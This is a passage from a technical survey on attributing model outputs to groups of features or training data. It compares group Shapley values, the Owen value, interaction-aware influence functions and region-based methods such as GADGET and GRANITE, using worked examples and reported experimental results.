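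The two sides also define symmetry and null players differently. Jullum and colleagues treat {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} as interchangeable, but Lee and colleagues' symmetry condition does not apply to these groups because they differ in size. The two blood-type columns, whose individual scores summed to −1 but whose group score was 0, never change the output when they switch together. Jullum and colleagues therefore count them as a null player, but Lee and colleagues do not, because switching a single column can change the output.

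Both uniqueness results are correct, so they cannot settle the dispute over whether the division into groups is a fact that the scores should reflect or an arrangement that they should ignore.

Jullum and colleagues' objection that the sum takes longer to compute is weaker for training data. Lee and colleagues estimate a group's sum without estimating each member's score. They start from the group's share of the records and correct it by testing how performance changes when a record from the group replaces one from outside it. For a group that makes up a fixed share of n records, the number of training runs grows only slightly faster than n. Adding up separate estimates with the same overall accuracy requires a number of runs that grows roughly as n². But the method relies on single records mattering less as the training set grows. A single feature can be decisive however many others are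 known, so the saving is not guaranteed for features.

### From data owners to features

The concern behind faithfulness applies to features, even though they receive no payments, if the person who chooses the partition also benefits from the scores. Suppose a lender has to disclose how much age and sex contribute to a decision, and the whole output is one interaction between these two features and nine others. If the nine form one group, the group of age and sex gets 50% of the credit. If the lender lists the nine separately, it gets 10%. The sum of the individual scores for age and sex is 2/11, or 18%, in both cases. A regulator could address the problem by requiring lenders to report this sum or by prescribing the groups in advance.

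The premise that the smallest units are given is harder to transfer. Faithfulness keeps a score stable when someone regroups the units, but not when someone redefines them. Chen, Chen and Ye give the example of a bankruptcy model that uses a company's total assets and retained earnings. An analyst can record the earnings in dollars or as a fraction of the assets without changing the predictions, but the summed score of the two features is 0.66 with dollars and 0.50 with the fraction. The group Shapley value is about 0.50 in both cases. So the sum is stable when the groups change, and the group Shapley value is stable when the coding inside a group changes, but neither is stable under both changes.

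Data markets have the same problem, because owners can copy records. Suppose A and B own identical records, one each, and either record is enough to train a perfect model. Each owner gets ½. If B adds a copy of its record, each of the three records gets ⅓, and B's total rises to ⅔. B's group Shapley value would stay at ½ as long as B remained one company. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates beforehand, but they consider it an open problem to prevent copying in general while still preventing shell companies. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) points out that existing valuation methods take the units of data as fixed, and it proposes grouping related content into clusters before valuing it. It describes this defence against multiplied content as complementary to faithfulness, Lee and colleagues' defence against multiplied companies.

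The sum also needs a meaningful value for every part of a group. This is usually not a problem with training data, because one can train a model on half of an owner's records. Very small sets are an exception, and Lee and colleagues suggest adding uninformative records to them, such as real cases with shuffled labels. With features, half of a group can be meaningless, for example when splitting the group produces a patient with two blood types.

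Lee and colleagues also recommend the sum for explaining models, and they test it on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their groups still consist of training records, divided by the patients' sex, age band, body-mass band or any combination of these. For each partition, they added up the group values within each age band. Under the group Shapley value, each of the three age bands came first in at least one partition, which shows that the choice of partition can change which group comes first on real data. Under the sum, the youngest band always came first. This result is less informative, because every partition adds up the same patients' scores and only estimation error can make the totals differ.

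The argument for faithfulness is therefore strongest when owners control the number of groups and the market can count and check the records. For features, it is reasonable when each one has its own meaning and the groups only shorten the report, but weak when the features in a group result from an arbitrary choice of coding.

### The Owen value

An analyst who prefers group Shapley values may still want scores for each group's members that add up to the group's value. The Owen value provides these. Guillermo Owen (not the Owen who worked on Sobol' indices) introduced it in 1977. It uses a line-up in which the members of each group arrive consecutively, with the groups in random order and the members in random order within each group.

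In the three-way interaction with groups {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, x₁ comes last in half of the allowed orderings, and x₂ and x₃ each come last in a quarter. The Owen values are therefore ½, ¼ and ¼. In general, each of the k groups in an interaction gets 1/k of the dividend, split equally among its members in the interaction.

The members' scores now depend on the partition, as the running example shows:

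| Partition | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature separate (Shapley value) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| {x₁, x₂} and {x₃} | 3.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| {x₁, x₃} and {x₂} | 3.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

In the second row, the scores of x₁ and x₂ add up to 6, the group Shapley value of A. In the last row, x₂ has the highest score, although it contributes less to the model than x₁ or x₃. All three features have a main effect of 1 and take part in the three-way interaction, but x₁ and x₃ also interact through the term 2x₁x₃. Feature x₂ scores highest only because it is alone in its group and receives the group's whole portion.

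Under the Owen value, two features that the model treats identically can receive different scores if they are in different groups, which *Dimensions of Power* lists as a violation of symmetry. The Owen value keeps the other Shapley conditions that the paper examines, including efficiency. It does not prevent shell companies, because the group totals are still group Shapley values.

Lee and colleagues' sum can give interchangeable groups different scores, and the Owen value can do the same to interchangeable features. Reporting group Shapley values alongside ordinary Shapley values avoids both problems, but the scores of a group's features generally don't add up to the group's score.

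Chen, Chen and Ye recommend the Owen value for credit models with natural groups. It requires less computation than the Shapley value because it uses only sets that contain part of one group and all or none of every other group. With five groups of ten features, that is at most about 82,000 sets, compared with about 10¹⁵ for the Shapley value.

### Adding up the influence of training examples

With scores other than Shapley values, adding up the members' scores can miss interactions inside the group. If two training examples are identical, removing either one alone may change nothing. Their leave-one-out scores then add up to zero, even if removing both would make the model much worse.

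This affects influence functions, which estimate how the removal of a training example would change some target, such as the loss on test data, without retraining the model. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' influences. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for interactions. Let dᵢ be the estimated shift in the model's parameters when example i is removed, and let d be the sum of these shifts over the group. The estimated change in the target is

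gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd,

where g is the slope of the target at the trained parameters and H is its curvature. The first term is the usual sum. The second contains a product dᵢᵀHdⱼ for every pair of examples, which is typically positive if the two removals push the model in the same direction.

The second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose a model has one parameter, each removal shifts it by 0.01, and the slope and curvature are both 1. Removing 400 examples shifts the parameter by 4, so the usual sum predicts a change of 4, but the curvature adds ½ × 4² = 8.

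For classifiers, Heo and colleagues show that the sign of the interaction depends on the labels. Similar examples with the same label are redundant, so adding both to the training data helps less than the sum of their separate influences. Similar examples with different labels complement each other, because together they help locate the boundary between the classes.

To test the estimates, Heo and colleagues used six combinations of data set and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a neural network for colour photographs. For each combination, they formed 50 groups of 400 training examples (100 for one small data set). Each group consisted of a randomly chosen example and the examples for which the model gave the most similar outputs. They retrained the model without each group and compared the actual changes in test loss with the estimates.

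The rank correlation between the usual sums and the actual changes ranged from strong on the handwritten digits to near zero on the harder tasks. The interaction term raised the correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67. Heo and colleagues deliberately chose groups of similar examples, for which sums are known to work badly, so the improvement may be smaller for more varied groups. Rank correlation also measures only how well the estimates order the groups, not how accurately they predict the size of the changes.

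The interaction term also helped to select training data. Heo and colleagues chose 5% of about 270,000 examples to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from a random choice. Adding the interaction term, which penalises candidates that resemble examples already chosen, raised the average to 66.9.

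The estimate includes interactions between pairs of examples but not among three or more. If a data market used the estimate as its value function, no owner could gain by splitting, because a split changes the totals only through interactions among at least three examples. A group's Shapley value would always equal the sum of its members' values. But this would hold only because the estimate omits the larger interactions, which could still affect the actual performance of the retrained models and make shell companies profitable.

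## Choosing groups and regions with little interaction between them

Different scores for the same group disagree because some effects involve more than one group. One remedy is to choose the groups so that every interaction falls inside one of them. The model is then groupwise additive, so under baseline or marginal removal, a group's different scores for a single prediction agree. Another remedy is to keep the features or groups and divide the cases into regions where they interact only weakly.

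### Shapley Sets

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, search automatically for the smallest groups that don't interact. One of their examples is

f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃

at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of 0. The Shapley value gives each feature 1, although resetting x₂ or x₃ to 0 would lower the output by 2 and resetting x₁ would lower it by only 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to {x₁} and 2 to {x₂, x₃}, and does not divide the 2 any further.

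To test whether two sets of features, I and J, interact, the algorithm draws two random cases, x and x′. It starts from x′, switches I, J or both to their values in x, and calculates

f(both switched) − f(I switched) − f(J switched) + f(neither switched).

The result is zero if the sets do not interact. In the example, moving from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) gives 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0 for {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, but 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 for {x₂} and {x₃}. The superset measure uses the same comparison of four runs.

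The algorithm builds the groups one at a time:

1. Take one feature and test it against all the remaining features at once.
2. If they interact, test each half of the remaining features, and keep halving until only single features are left. Add those that interact to the group.
3. Test the enlarged group against the rest in the same way. When nothing else interacts with it, close the group and start the next one.

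A single test can rule out interactions for a large set of features, so the number of tests for n features grows as n log n. For 1,000 features, this means on the order of 10,000 tests, compared with 499,500 for testing every pair. Each group's score then requires only one more value of v.

The same procedure works with conditional removal, which also puts dependent features together. Let f = x₁ + x₃, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₃ that the model ignores, x₁ is independent of both, and all three have mean 0. At (1, 1, 1), the conditional Shapley values are 1, ½ and ½. If the analyst drops the unused copy from the data, the score of x₃ doubles to 1. Shapley Sets gives {x₂, x₃} a score of 1, and x₃ alone also gets 1 once the copy is gone. (Sivill and Flach write that x₂ and x₃ would both have higher Shapley values than x₁. They have lower ones, but the point about the copy still holds.)

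An experiment with a tree ensemble trained on a linear target supports this argument. When Sivill and Flach added an unused copy of one feature, the average error of the conditional Shapley values, measured against the known coefficients, rose from 0.073 to 0.150. The error of Shapley Sets rose only from 0.071 to 0.074.

Another experiment compared Shapley Sets with the Shapley value on three artificial functions of seven features. In it, the correct answer for each feature was the value of its whole group, so any method that divides this value among the members had to fail. Shapley Sets had an error of zero, and the Shapley value had errors between 0.3 and 1.1. The comparison is therefore less informative than it looks, but the zero error does show that the algorithm found the right groups in all three functions.

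### When everything interacts

In the running example, the term 6x₁x₂x₃ links all three features, so Shapley Sets returns one group with a score of 11, which is just the difference to explain. Sivill and Flach acknowledge this limit, using x₁x₂x₃ as their example, and note that the result at least shows that the model can't be separated.

Large groups can form even if each feature interacts with few others. In the model x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x₉₉x₁₀₀, no feature interacts with more than two others, but these interactions link all 100 features into one group.

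Trained models are rarely exactly separable, so the algorithm ignores interactions below a threshold. A low threshold can merge nearly all the features into one group, while a high one leaves interactions between groups, so the scores may not add up to the prediction. On a diabetes data set, their sum differed from the prediction by about 0.02 on average, compared with 0.004 for a standard approximation of the Shapley value. Sivill and Flach attribute this error largely to the threshold. They also found that the groups varied widely under conditional removal, because it is hard to decide how much correlation should count.

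The test can also miss interactions. If two independent features interact only when both are above their 99th percentiles, the interaction shows up in only about one in 2,500 random pairs of cases. Halving causes a different problem under conditional removal. Suppose the model is 6x₁x₂x₃ and the features are independent with mean 0. Feature x₁ interacts with {x₂, x₃} together, but not with x₂ or x₃ separately, because averaging over the third feature removes the term. The algorithm therefore puts each feature in its own group with a score of 0, although the output at (1, 1, 1) is 6. With baseline removal, the random reference values usually prevent this.

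### Scoring how far a group acts as a unit

If no partition separates the interactions, an analyst might still want to know which features the model treats as a unit. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, propose a score for this. They call a group of features a coalition and describe the model's output with two kinds of interaction:

- An AND interaction contributes its effect only if all its members are present. In "raining cats and dogs", the meaning "heavy rain" disappears if any of the words is missing.
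- An OR interaction contributes its effect if at least one member is present. In "boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to make a film review negative.

If the analysis uses only AND interactions, they are the dividends. An OR interaction combines several dividends into one effect. For example, an OR effect of −1 for two words corresponds to a dividend of −1 for each word and +1 for the pair.

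Zheng and colleagues prove that the Shapley value divides both kinds of effect equally among their members. They then define the score of a coalition S as

C(S) = Σ (|S| / |T|) · [ I_and(T) + I_or(T) ], summed over all the sets T that contain the whole of S.

Their main theorem is that the Shapley values of S's members add up to C(S) plus those members' shares of the interactions that contain some but not all of them. Zheng and colleagues call this second part the conflict between the coalition's score and its members' scores.

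For group A = {x₁, x₂} in the running example, with all effects treated as AND interactions, the three scores are:

| Effect | Sum of members' Shapley values | Coalition score | Group Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2x₁x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6x₁x₂x₃ | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The coalition score measures joint action, not a group's contribution to the output, so the score of {x₁, x₂} excludes any effect that x₁ or x₂ has without the other. For the additive function f = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), this coalition gets 0, although it produces the entire output. Its group Shapley value is 2, the sum of its members' values. If a feature that has no effect on the model's output is added to any coalition, the coalition's score becomes 0, while its group Shapley value stays the same.

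The theorem therefore does not explain why group Shapley values differ from the sums of their members' values. In the additive function, the conflict is 2 but the two scores are equal. In f = x₁x₂x₃, the coalition {x₁, x₂} has no conflict, because the only interaction contains both members, but the two scores differ by the amount the remainder formula gives.

The score also depends on how the analysis divides the output between AND and OR interactions. Zheng and colleagues choose the division that minimises the total absolute size of all the effects, but more than one division can reach that minimum. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) can be described as two single-feature effects of 1, or as an AND effect of 1 and an OR effect of 1 for the pair. The second description also fits because the OR effect alone gives 1 when one feature is present, and the two effects together give 2 when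 both are. The total absolute size is 2 under both descriptions, but the coalition score is 0 under the first and 2 under the second.

### Three measures of a coalition's faithfulness

Zheng and colleagues call a coalition faithful if the model mostly uses its members together. They propose three measures, each between 0 and 1:

- R(i) compares two parts of member i's Shapley value, the part from interactions that contain the whole coalition and the part from interactions that contain only some of it. It is the absolute size of the first part divided by the sum of both absolute sizes.
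- R′(i) makes the same comparison but takes the absolute size of each interaction before adding them up, so that positive and negative interactions cannot cancel.
- Q(S) applies the method of R′ to all the members together.

In the running example, again with AND interactions only, Q is 4/7, or 0.57, for {x₁, x₂} and 6/8, or 0.75, for {x₁, x₃}. The second pair is the better coalition because its members also share the term 2x₁x₃. But Q doesn't penalise interactions with outside features as long as all the coalition's members take part, so a coalition with a perfect Q can still interact with the rest of the model. Any feature on its own also has a Q of 1, so analysts can use Q to compare candidate groups but not to decide whether grouping is worthwhile.

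Zheng and colleagues first tested the measures on networks trained to reproduce 20 artificial functions with known interactions. The average Q was 0.95 for coalitions whose members always appeared together in the interactions, 0.59 for mixed cases, and 0.01 for coalitions whose members never all appeared in the same interaction.

For text, they trained two language models, BERT-large and LLaMA, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of about 0.74 in both models. The words "rivaling blair", which cut the film title *Blair Witch* in half, had a Q of 0.43 in BERT-large. These values fit human intuition, but they come from individual sentences. The gap is also much smaller than in the artificial functions, so a general threshold would be hard to set.

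For images, they divided each picture into an 8 × 8 grid and chose ten regions by hand. Coalitions that formed a recognisable part, such as a horse's head, scored higher than random ones in the examples they present. They used only ten regions because the method needs the model's output for every combination of regions. There are 1,024 combinations for ten regions and about 10¹⁹ for all 64.

In the last application, Zheng and colleagues studied KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, and calculated how groups of stones affect its estimate of White's advantage. Professional players selected ten stones in each position, and the other stones stayed on the board as a fixed background. Some of the resulting coalitions matched classical shapes, while others did not fit the intuition of the five expert players they consulted. The experts said they had learned something from the unfamiliar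 coalitions, but nobody tested whether this improved their play. Removing stones also creates positions that might never arise in a real game, so an unfamiliar coalition could be either a real strategic pattern or a by-product of those positions.

### Grouping by statistical dependence

A more common approach is to group features that depend on each other in the data, as Alexey Miroshnikov and colleagues propose. They measure dependence with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships. If the resulting groups are independent of each other, marginal and conditional removal give the same result.

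Such groups can still interact, because the method looks only at the data and never at the model:

| Model | Features | Grouping by dependence | Grouping by the model's interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | Independent | Separate | Together |
| x₁ + x₂ | Nearly identical | Together | Separate |

In the first row, grouping by dependence leaves the whole interaction between the groups.

Shapley Sets with conditional removal groups features that interact in the model or are dependent in the data, so its groups tend to be larger. Sivill and Flach suggest also running it with marginal removal and comparing the results. For the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, if x₁ depends on x₂ in the data, marginal removal gives the groups {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, while conditional removal puts all three features in one group. The difference shows that x₁ joins the other features because of dependence in the data, not interaction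 in the model.

### Dividing the cases instead of the features

Some interactions almost disappear if one looks at the right cases separately. Take

f = x₁ · sign(x₂),

where sign(x₂) is 1 for positive x₂ and −1 for negative x₂. The features are independent and x₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative. If x₁ has mean 0, the interaction accounts for all of the variance. But for cases with positive x₂ the model is just x₁, and for cases with negative x₂ it is −x₁. Neither region contains an interaction. For a case with x₁ = 1 and a positive x₂, the scores are:

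| Score | x₁, all cases | x₂, all cases | x₁, region x₂ > 0 | x₂, region x₂ > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Full effect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Inside the region, all the scores agree. They no longer attribute anything to x₂, although it determines whether x₁ raises or lowers the output. That information is now in the boundary between the regions, so an explanation has to include the boundary along with the scores.

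*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces GADGET, an algorithm that finds regions with little interaction between features. For each case, it varies one feature, records the model's output, and shifts the resulting curve so that its average is zero. If the feature doesn't interact with any others, the curves for all the cases are identical, so their spread around the average curve measures interaction. GADGET tries many splits of the data, each at some value of one feature, and keeps the split that reduces the spread the most. It then repeats the search within each part, as in growing a decision tree.

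In the example above, the curves for x₁ are straight lines that slope up for half of the cases and down for the other half, so their average is flat. GADGET's developers tested a similar function, 3x₁ · sign(x₃) + x₃, with a neural network trained on 500 noisy cases. The algorithm split the data at x₃ = −0.003, very close to 0, where the sign changes, and this split alone removed 99% of the spread.

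GADGET also works with SHAP values, but the analyst should recalculate them within each region. Values calculated on all the data give x₁ only half the slope it has in each region, because they assign the other half of the interaction to x₃.

### GRANITE and groups within regions

GRANITE, a 2026 method by Herbinger and colleagues, searches directly for regions in which two chosen explanations agree. It reduces interactions when the explanations are the pure and full effects, and dependence when they are marginal and conditional scores.

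One of their examples includes the terms x₃ + 2x₄, where x₃ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and x₄ varies around x₃ with a standard deviation of 1. At x₄ = 1, the marginal pure effect of x₄ is 2. The conditional pure effect is about 2.76, because x₃ is more likely to be 1 when x₄ is high. Splitting the cases by x₃ makes x₃ constant within each region, so x₄ provides no information about it and the two effects are equal.

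On a data set of hourly bicycle rentals, Herbinger and colleagues measured how much disagreement remained as the number of regions grew. For a tree ensemble, as a percentage of the disagreement without regions, they found:

| Scores compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure effects on predictions | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Full and pure effects on performance | 42% | 16% | 6% |
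| Conditional and marginal pure effects on predictions | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Conditional and marginal permutation importance | 26% | 6% | 3% |

They measured this on test data that the algorithm had not used to find the regions, and got similar results for a neural network and a random forest. The first split largely separates working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

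These figures are for single features, but GRANITE can also compare the scores of groups. It then reduces only the interactions between groups and leaves those inside a group alone, which can save regions. Suppose the features in the running example are +1 or −1 with equal probability. For cases with x₃ = 1, the model becomes

1 + 3x₁ + x₂ + 6x₁x₂.

This expression has no interaction between A = {x₁, x₂} and B = {x₃}, and the same is true for x₃ = −1. Two regions are therefore enough to remove the between-group interaction, which accounted for 93% of the variance. Removing the interaction between x₁ and x₂ as well would require four regions.

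At (1, 1, 1), A now has a score of 10 and B a score of 0, compared with group Shapley values of 6 and 5 when computed over all cases. The average output is also different, at 1 in this region and 0 overall. Scores from different regions are therefore measured relative to different averages and aren't directly comparable.

(The proof for groups in the appendix of GRANITE contains a formula that omits interactions between a whole group and outside features. It would drop 6x₁x₂x₃ from the scores of A. The paper's definitions of group scores include such interactions.)

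Herbinger and colleagues applied the group version to data on 442 diabetes patients, with three groups of features: demographics, body measurements and laboratory markers. Across all patients, body measurements were slightly more important than laboratory markers. Among patients with a low body-mass index, laboratory markers were by far the most important group, and body measurements were the least important. Part of this change is expected, because body-mass index is one of the body measurements and varies less within a region defined by it. The sample is also small for comparing several regions.

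### More regions and unstable splits

The sign function is an ideal case because the effect of x₁ changes abruptly at one point. For a smooth interaction such as x₁x₂, with both features independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, every region of positive size still contains some interaction. The remaining interaction has 25% of the original interaction's variance with two equal regions, 6% with four and 1.6% with eight.

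Boundaries can also create artificial differences between similar cases. If the analyst splits x₁x₂ at x₂ = 0, x₂ averages ½ on one side and −½ on the other. Two cases with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = ±0.01 have almost the same output, but the pure effect of x₁ is ½ when x₂ = 0.01 and −½ when x₂ = −0.01. The full effects are only 0.01 and −0.01, and the gap between the pure and full effects shows that the regions are still too coarse.

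When features are correlated, the algorithm may choose the wrong split. GADGET's developers repeated their test 30 times with different correlations between x₁ and x₃. Up to a correlation of 0.7, the algorithm always split on x₃ first. At 0.9, the version based on partial dependence split on x₁ instead in 30% of the runs with the neural network. The version based on SHAP values did so in 3%, and the version based on accumulated local effects never did. Partial dependence probably did worse because it relies on the network's output for unrealistic combinations of x₁ and x₃. The network's test error was lowest in the setting with the least reliable splits, so a good fit does not show that the splits are reliable.

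The number of regions also varied. In a test where the correct number was five, the version based on partial dependence found a median of five regions, but individual runs found between two and eleven. Accumulated local effects, which had chosen the first split most reliably, produced too many regions, with medians of seven and nine for the two models.

GADGET's developers recommend first checking which features interact at all, to avoid unnecessary splits. Their procedure PINT shuffles the target, retrains the model many times, and keeps only the features whose curves spread more in the original model than in nearly all the retrained ones. In a test where one feature was nearly a copy of an interacting feature, GADGET without PINT also split on the copy, and occasionally on an irrelevant feature. With PINT first selecting the features, it split only on the two that interacted. Like the reference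 distribution for the H-statistic, this check requires retraining, so someone who can only query a finished model can't use it.

Computation limits how many cases the algorithm can use to find the regions. GRANITE combines each case's value of a feature with the other features of every other case, so ten features and 1,000 cases require about 10 million model outputs. Herbinger and colleagues therefore use samples of 1,000 to 2,000 cases to search for the regions.

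More regions also give the reader more curves to examine. On simulated data from a robot arm with eight joint angles, GRANITE found eight regions, which meant 64 curves instead of eight. Herbinger and colleagues then removed only interactions among three or more features, which reduced the number of regions to four. The interaction between the same two joint angles had opposite signs in two of these regions, which an average over all cases would have hidden.

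## Reporting a few interactions and the variation they leave out

An analyst can report an interaction as a separate term instead of dividing it among groups. For two groups, this takes only three numbers. In the running example at (1, 1, 1), A contributes 2, B contributes 1 and their interaction contributes 8. A reader can calculate the pure effects, the full effects and the group Shapley values from these numbers.

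The list soon becomes too long, because each additional feature or group doubles the number of possible terms. With 50 features, there are 20,875 possible effects even when interactions are limited to three features. Practical methods therefore show only some of the terms. Interaction indices include the larger interactions in the terms they show, while low-order surrogate models leave them out.

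### Interaction indices

An interaction index of order n gives a score to every set of up to n features. The Shapley value is the case n = 1. Three indices extend it to higher orders:

- n-Shapley values, which Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, introduced, start from the ordinary Shapley values and add larger sets step by step. At order 2, a pair gets 1/(t − 1) of every dividend that involves it and t features in all. Each feature's own score then falls by half of the scores of its pairs, which keeps the total the same.
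- The Shapley-Taylor index keeps the dividends of sets with fewer than n features as they are. It divides each larger dividend equally among the sets of n features inside it.
- Faith-Shap chooses the scores whose sums come closest to v over all sets of features, with more weight on very small and very large sets. The sums must match v exactly when no features are known and when all are.

At order 2, they give these scores for the running example at (1, 1, 1):

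| Set | Dividend | n-Shapley | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| x₁, x₃ | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| x₂, x₃ | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| all | 6 | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Sum | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Every column adds up to 11, so nothing seems to be missing. Yet all three indices report an interaction between x₁ and x₂, whose dividend is zero, and two of them report no main effects at all. The three-way interaction causes both errors, because the indices have to put its 6 units somewhere. (n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap agree here only because the example is small. A pair inside a four-way interaction gets 1/3 of the dividend from the first and 3/10 from the second.)

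### When the scores recover the model

These errors disappear if the order is high enough. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model has no interactions of more than n features, the scores from all three indices of order n equal the model's effects. The result holds for marginal removal, and for conditional removal if the features are independent. Without the term 6x₁x₂x₃, for example, all three columns in the table would match the dividends.

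By the theorem with n = 1, marginal Shapley values recover any sum of single-feature terms, no matter how nonlinear the terms or how dependent the features. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this with the standard approximation, Kernel SHAP, on an additive model trained on travel data. For the feature they plotted, the scores lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

The analyst doesn't know a black box's order in advance, but can raise n and see whether the existing scores change. If they do, the previous n was too low.

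Sampling error limits this approach. Bordt and von Luxburg tested it on functions of ten features that alternate between 0 and 1 like the squares of a chessboard, so all the variation comes from one interaction of known size. They estimated each value of v by averaging over 100 to 1,000,000 samples. With enough samples, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but no reasonable number of samples was enough to measure it. With too few samples, the errors appeared as lower-order effects that the function did not contain.

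### A tidy plot of a small part of the model

A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the black box. If it contains only effects up to a chosen order, its output can differ from the black box's, and an analyst can measure the difference. In the running example, the shares of variance are:

| Surrogate | Variance captured | Variance omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise additive, with groups A and B | 3 of 43 (7%) | 93% |
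| All effects of up to two features | 7 of 43 (16%) | 84% |

If each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the second surrogate is wrong by 6 in all eight possible cases. At (1, −1, 1), for example, the model returns −3 and the surrogate returns 3. Plots of the surrogate would still look clear and complete, with three straight lines for the main effects and one simple surface for x₁ and x₃.

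An explanation that reports only a few interactions should include the share of variance it omits, because the plots don't show it. An explanation about feature groups should also include the share due to interactions between groups.

### Maximum Interpretation Decomposition

Maximum Interpretation Decomposition, a method by Iwasawa and Matsumori, makes the omitted share its objective. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, present software for it. Among all functions F that are sums of effects of up to m features, the method looks for the one with the smallest uninterpreted variation ratio,

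U = E[(f(X) − F(X))²] / Var(f(X)).

Each effect must also average to zero given the values of any smaller set of its features, as in the generalized functional ANOVA. If the features are independent, the result is functional ANOVA without the larger interactions. For the running example at m = 2, U is then 36/43.

The software works in four steps:

1. Run the black box on every row of a data set.
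2. Place a grid of points along each feature and treat the height of each effect at each grid point as an unknown number.
3. Find the heights that reproduce the black box's outputs with the smallest squared error, subject to the zero-average conditions. If several solutions fit equally well, take the one with the smallest effects.
4. Calculate U.

Asashiba and colleagues tried this on a neural network with ten independent features. The target depended on five of them, through one two-way interaction and the separate effects of the other three, plus some noise. A surrogate with ten main effects and 45 pairwise interactions had a U of 0.0012 on the 2,000 training cases and 0.0053 on 2,000 new ones. Both are very low, but the second is more than four times the first, which is a good reason to report U for new data. The task suited the method because the target had no interactions of more than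 two features.

The time needed grows quickly with the number of features because the number of feature pairs grows quickly too. With 16 features and 10,000 rows, the surrogate had 3,400 unknowns, and solving for them took between 18 seconds and half an hour, depending on the numerical method.

Maximum Interpretation Decomposition runs the black box only on real rows, so it avoids the impossible combinations of feature values that distort partial dependence. Asashiba and colleagues showed this by training 50 neural networks, each on 200 cases in which two features were nearly equal. The networks agreed with the true function where there were data, but not necessarily elsewhere. Maximum Interpretation Decomposition recovered the true effects in every trial, while the partial dependence curves diverged from them.

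The drawback is that a feature the model ignores can receive credit. Suppose f = 2x₁ and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Choosing the smallest effects then gives each feature half of the output. As with conditional removal, the explanation reflects how the features are related in the data but misrepresents which ones the model uses.

The software can also turn the surrogate's effects into Shapley values by dividing each effect equally among its features. These values explain the surrogate, not the black box. In the running example with m = 2, they are 2, 1 and 2 at (1, 1, 1), which add up to 5 instead of 11.

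### Stacked orthogonality

In *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*, Köhler, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) also replace the black box with a sum of simpler functions. Their condition, stacked orthogonality, requires the main effects to capture as much of the model's behaviour as possible.

The method first fits a neural additive model, which is a sum of separate neural networks that each take only some of the features as input. During training, a network for two features can learn something that a main effect could express. The method corrects this after training by orthogonalising the functions, much as purification does for tree ensembles.

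In an earlier version, Köhler, Rügamer and Schmid (2024) present the method as avoiding two problems of older approaches, extrapolation and hidden interactions. The 2025 paper applies it to the biological condition of streams in the Chesapeake Bay watershed and describes the results as plausible. This is encouraging, but a surrogate that looks plausible to an ecologist can still omit much of the variation in the black box's predictions.

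### Screening interactions before fitting them

A surrogate that includes every three-way interaction is usually too large to fit. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-ANOVA*, therefore use the black box to find out which interactions are worth including. For a set S of features, they calculate

I(S) = E[ Var(D_S f | X_S) ],

where D_S f is the derivative of the output with respect to all the features in S, and the variance is over the other features. For a single feature, D_S f is the slope of the output along that feature. If the slope changes when other features change, the feature interacts with them. Choi and colleagues prove that I(S) is zero exactly when no larger effect contains S.

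The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Drop every feature whose total effect is below a threshold.
2. Estimate the slopes by moving a feature slightly up and down and comparing the black box's outputs.
3. Drop all interactions that involve a feature with a low I.
4. Move on to pairs, then triples and so on. Consider a set only if all its subsets with one feature fewer have passed, and drop every larger interaction that contains a set with a low I.
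5. Fit a small neural network for each remaining effect, so that their sum reproduces the black box's outputs as closely as possible.

In the running example, the derivative for x₁ and x₂ is 6x₃, which has a variance of 36. The pair therefore passes even though its own effect is zero, and the algorithm moves on to the three-way interaction. A search that kept only pairs with strong effects of their own would have missed that interaction.

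Choi and colleagues tested Meta-ANOVA's screening on ten artificial functions with known interactions. They measured how often a pair that interacts ranks above one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.92, with scores on individual functions ranging from 0.75 to 1. Two methods that use the weights of a neural network did slightly better, at 0.95 and 0.96, but they don't work for other kinds of model.

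They also compared the accuracy of the surrogates with that of the original models on five real data sets, averaging over ten random splits:

| Data set | Measure | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
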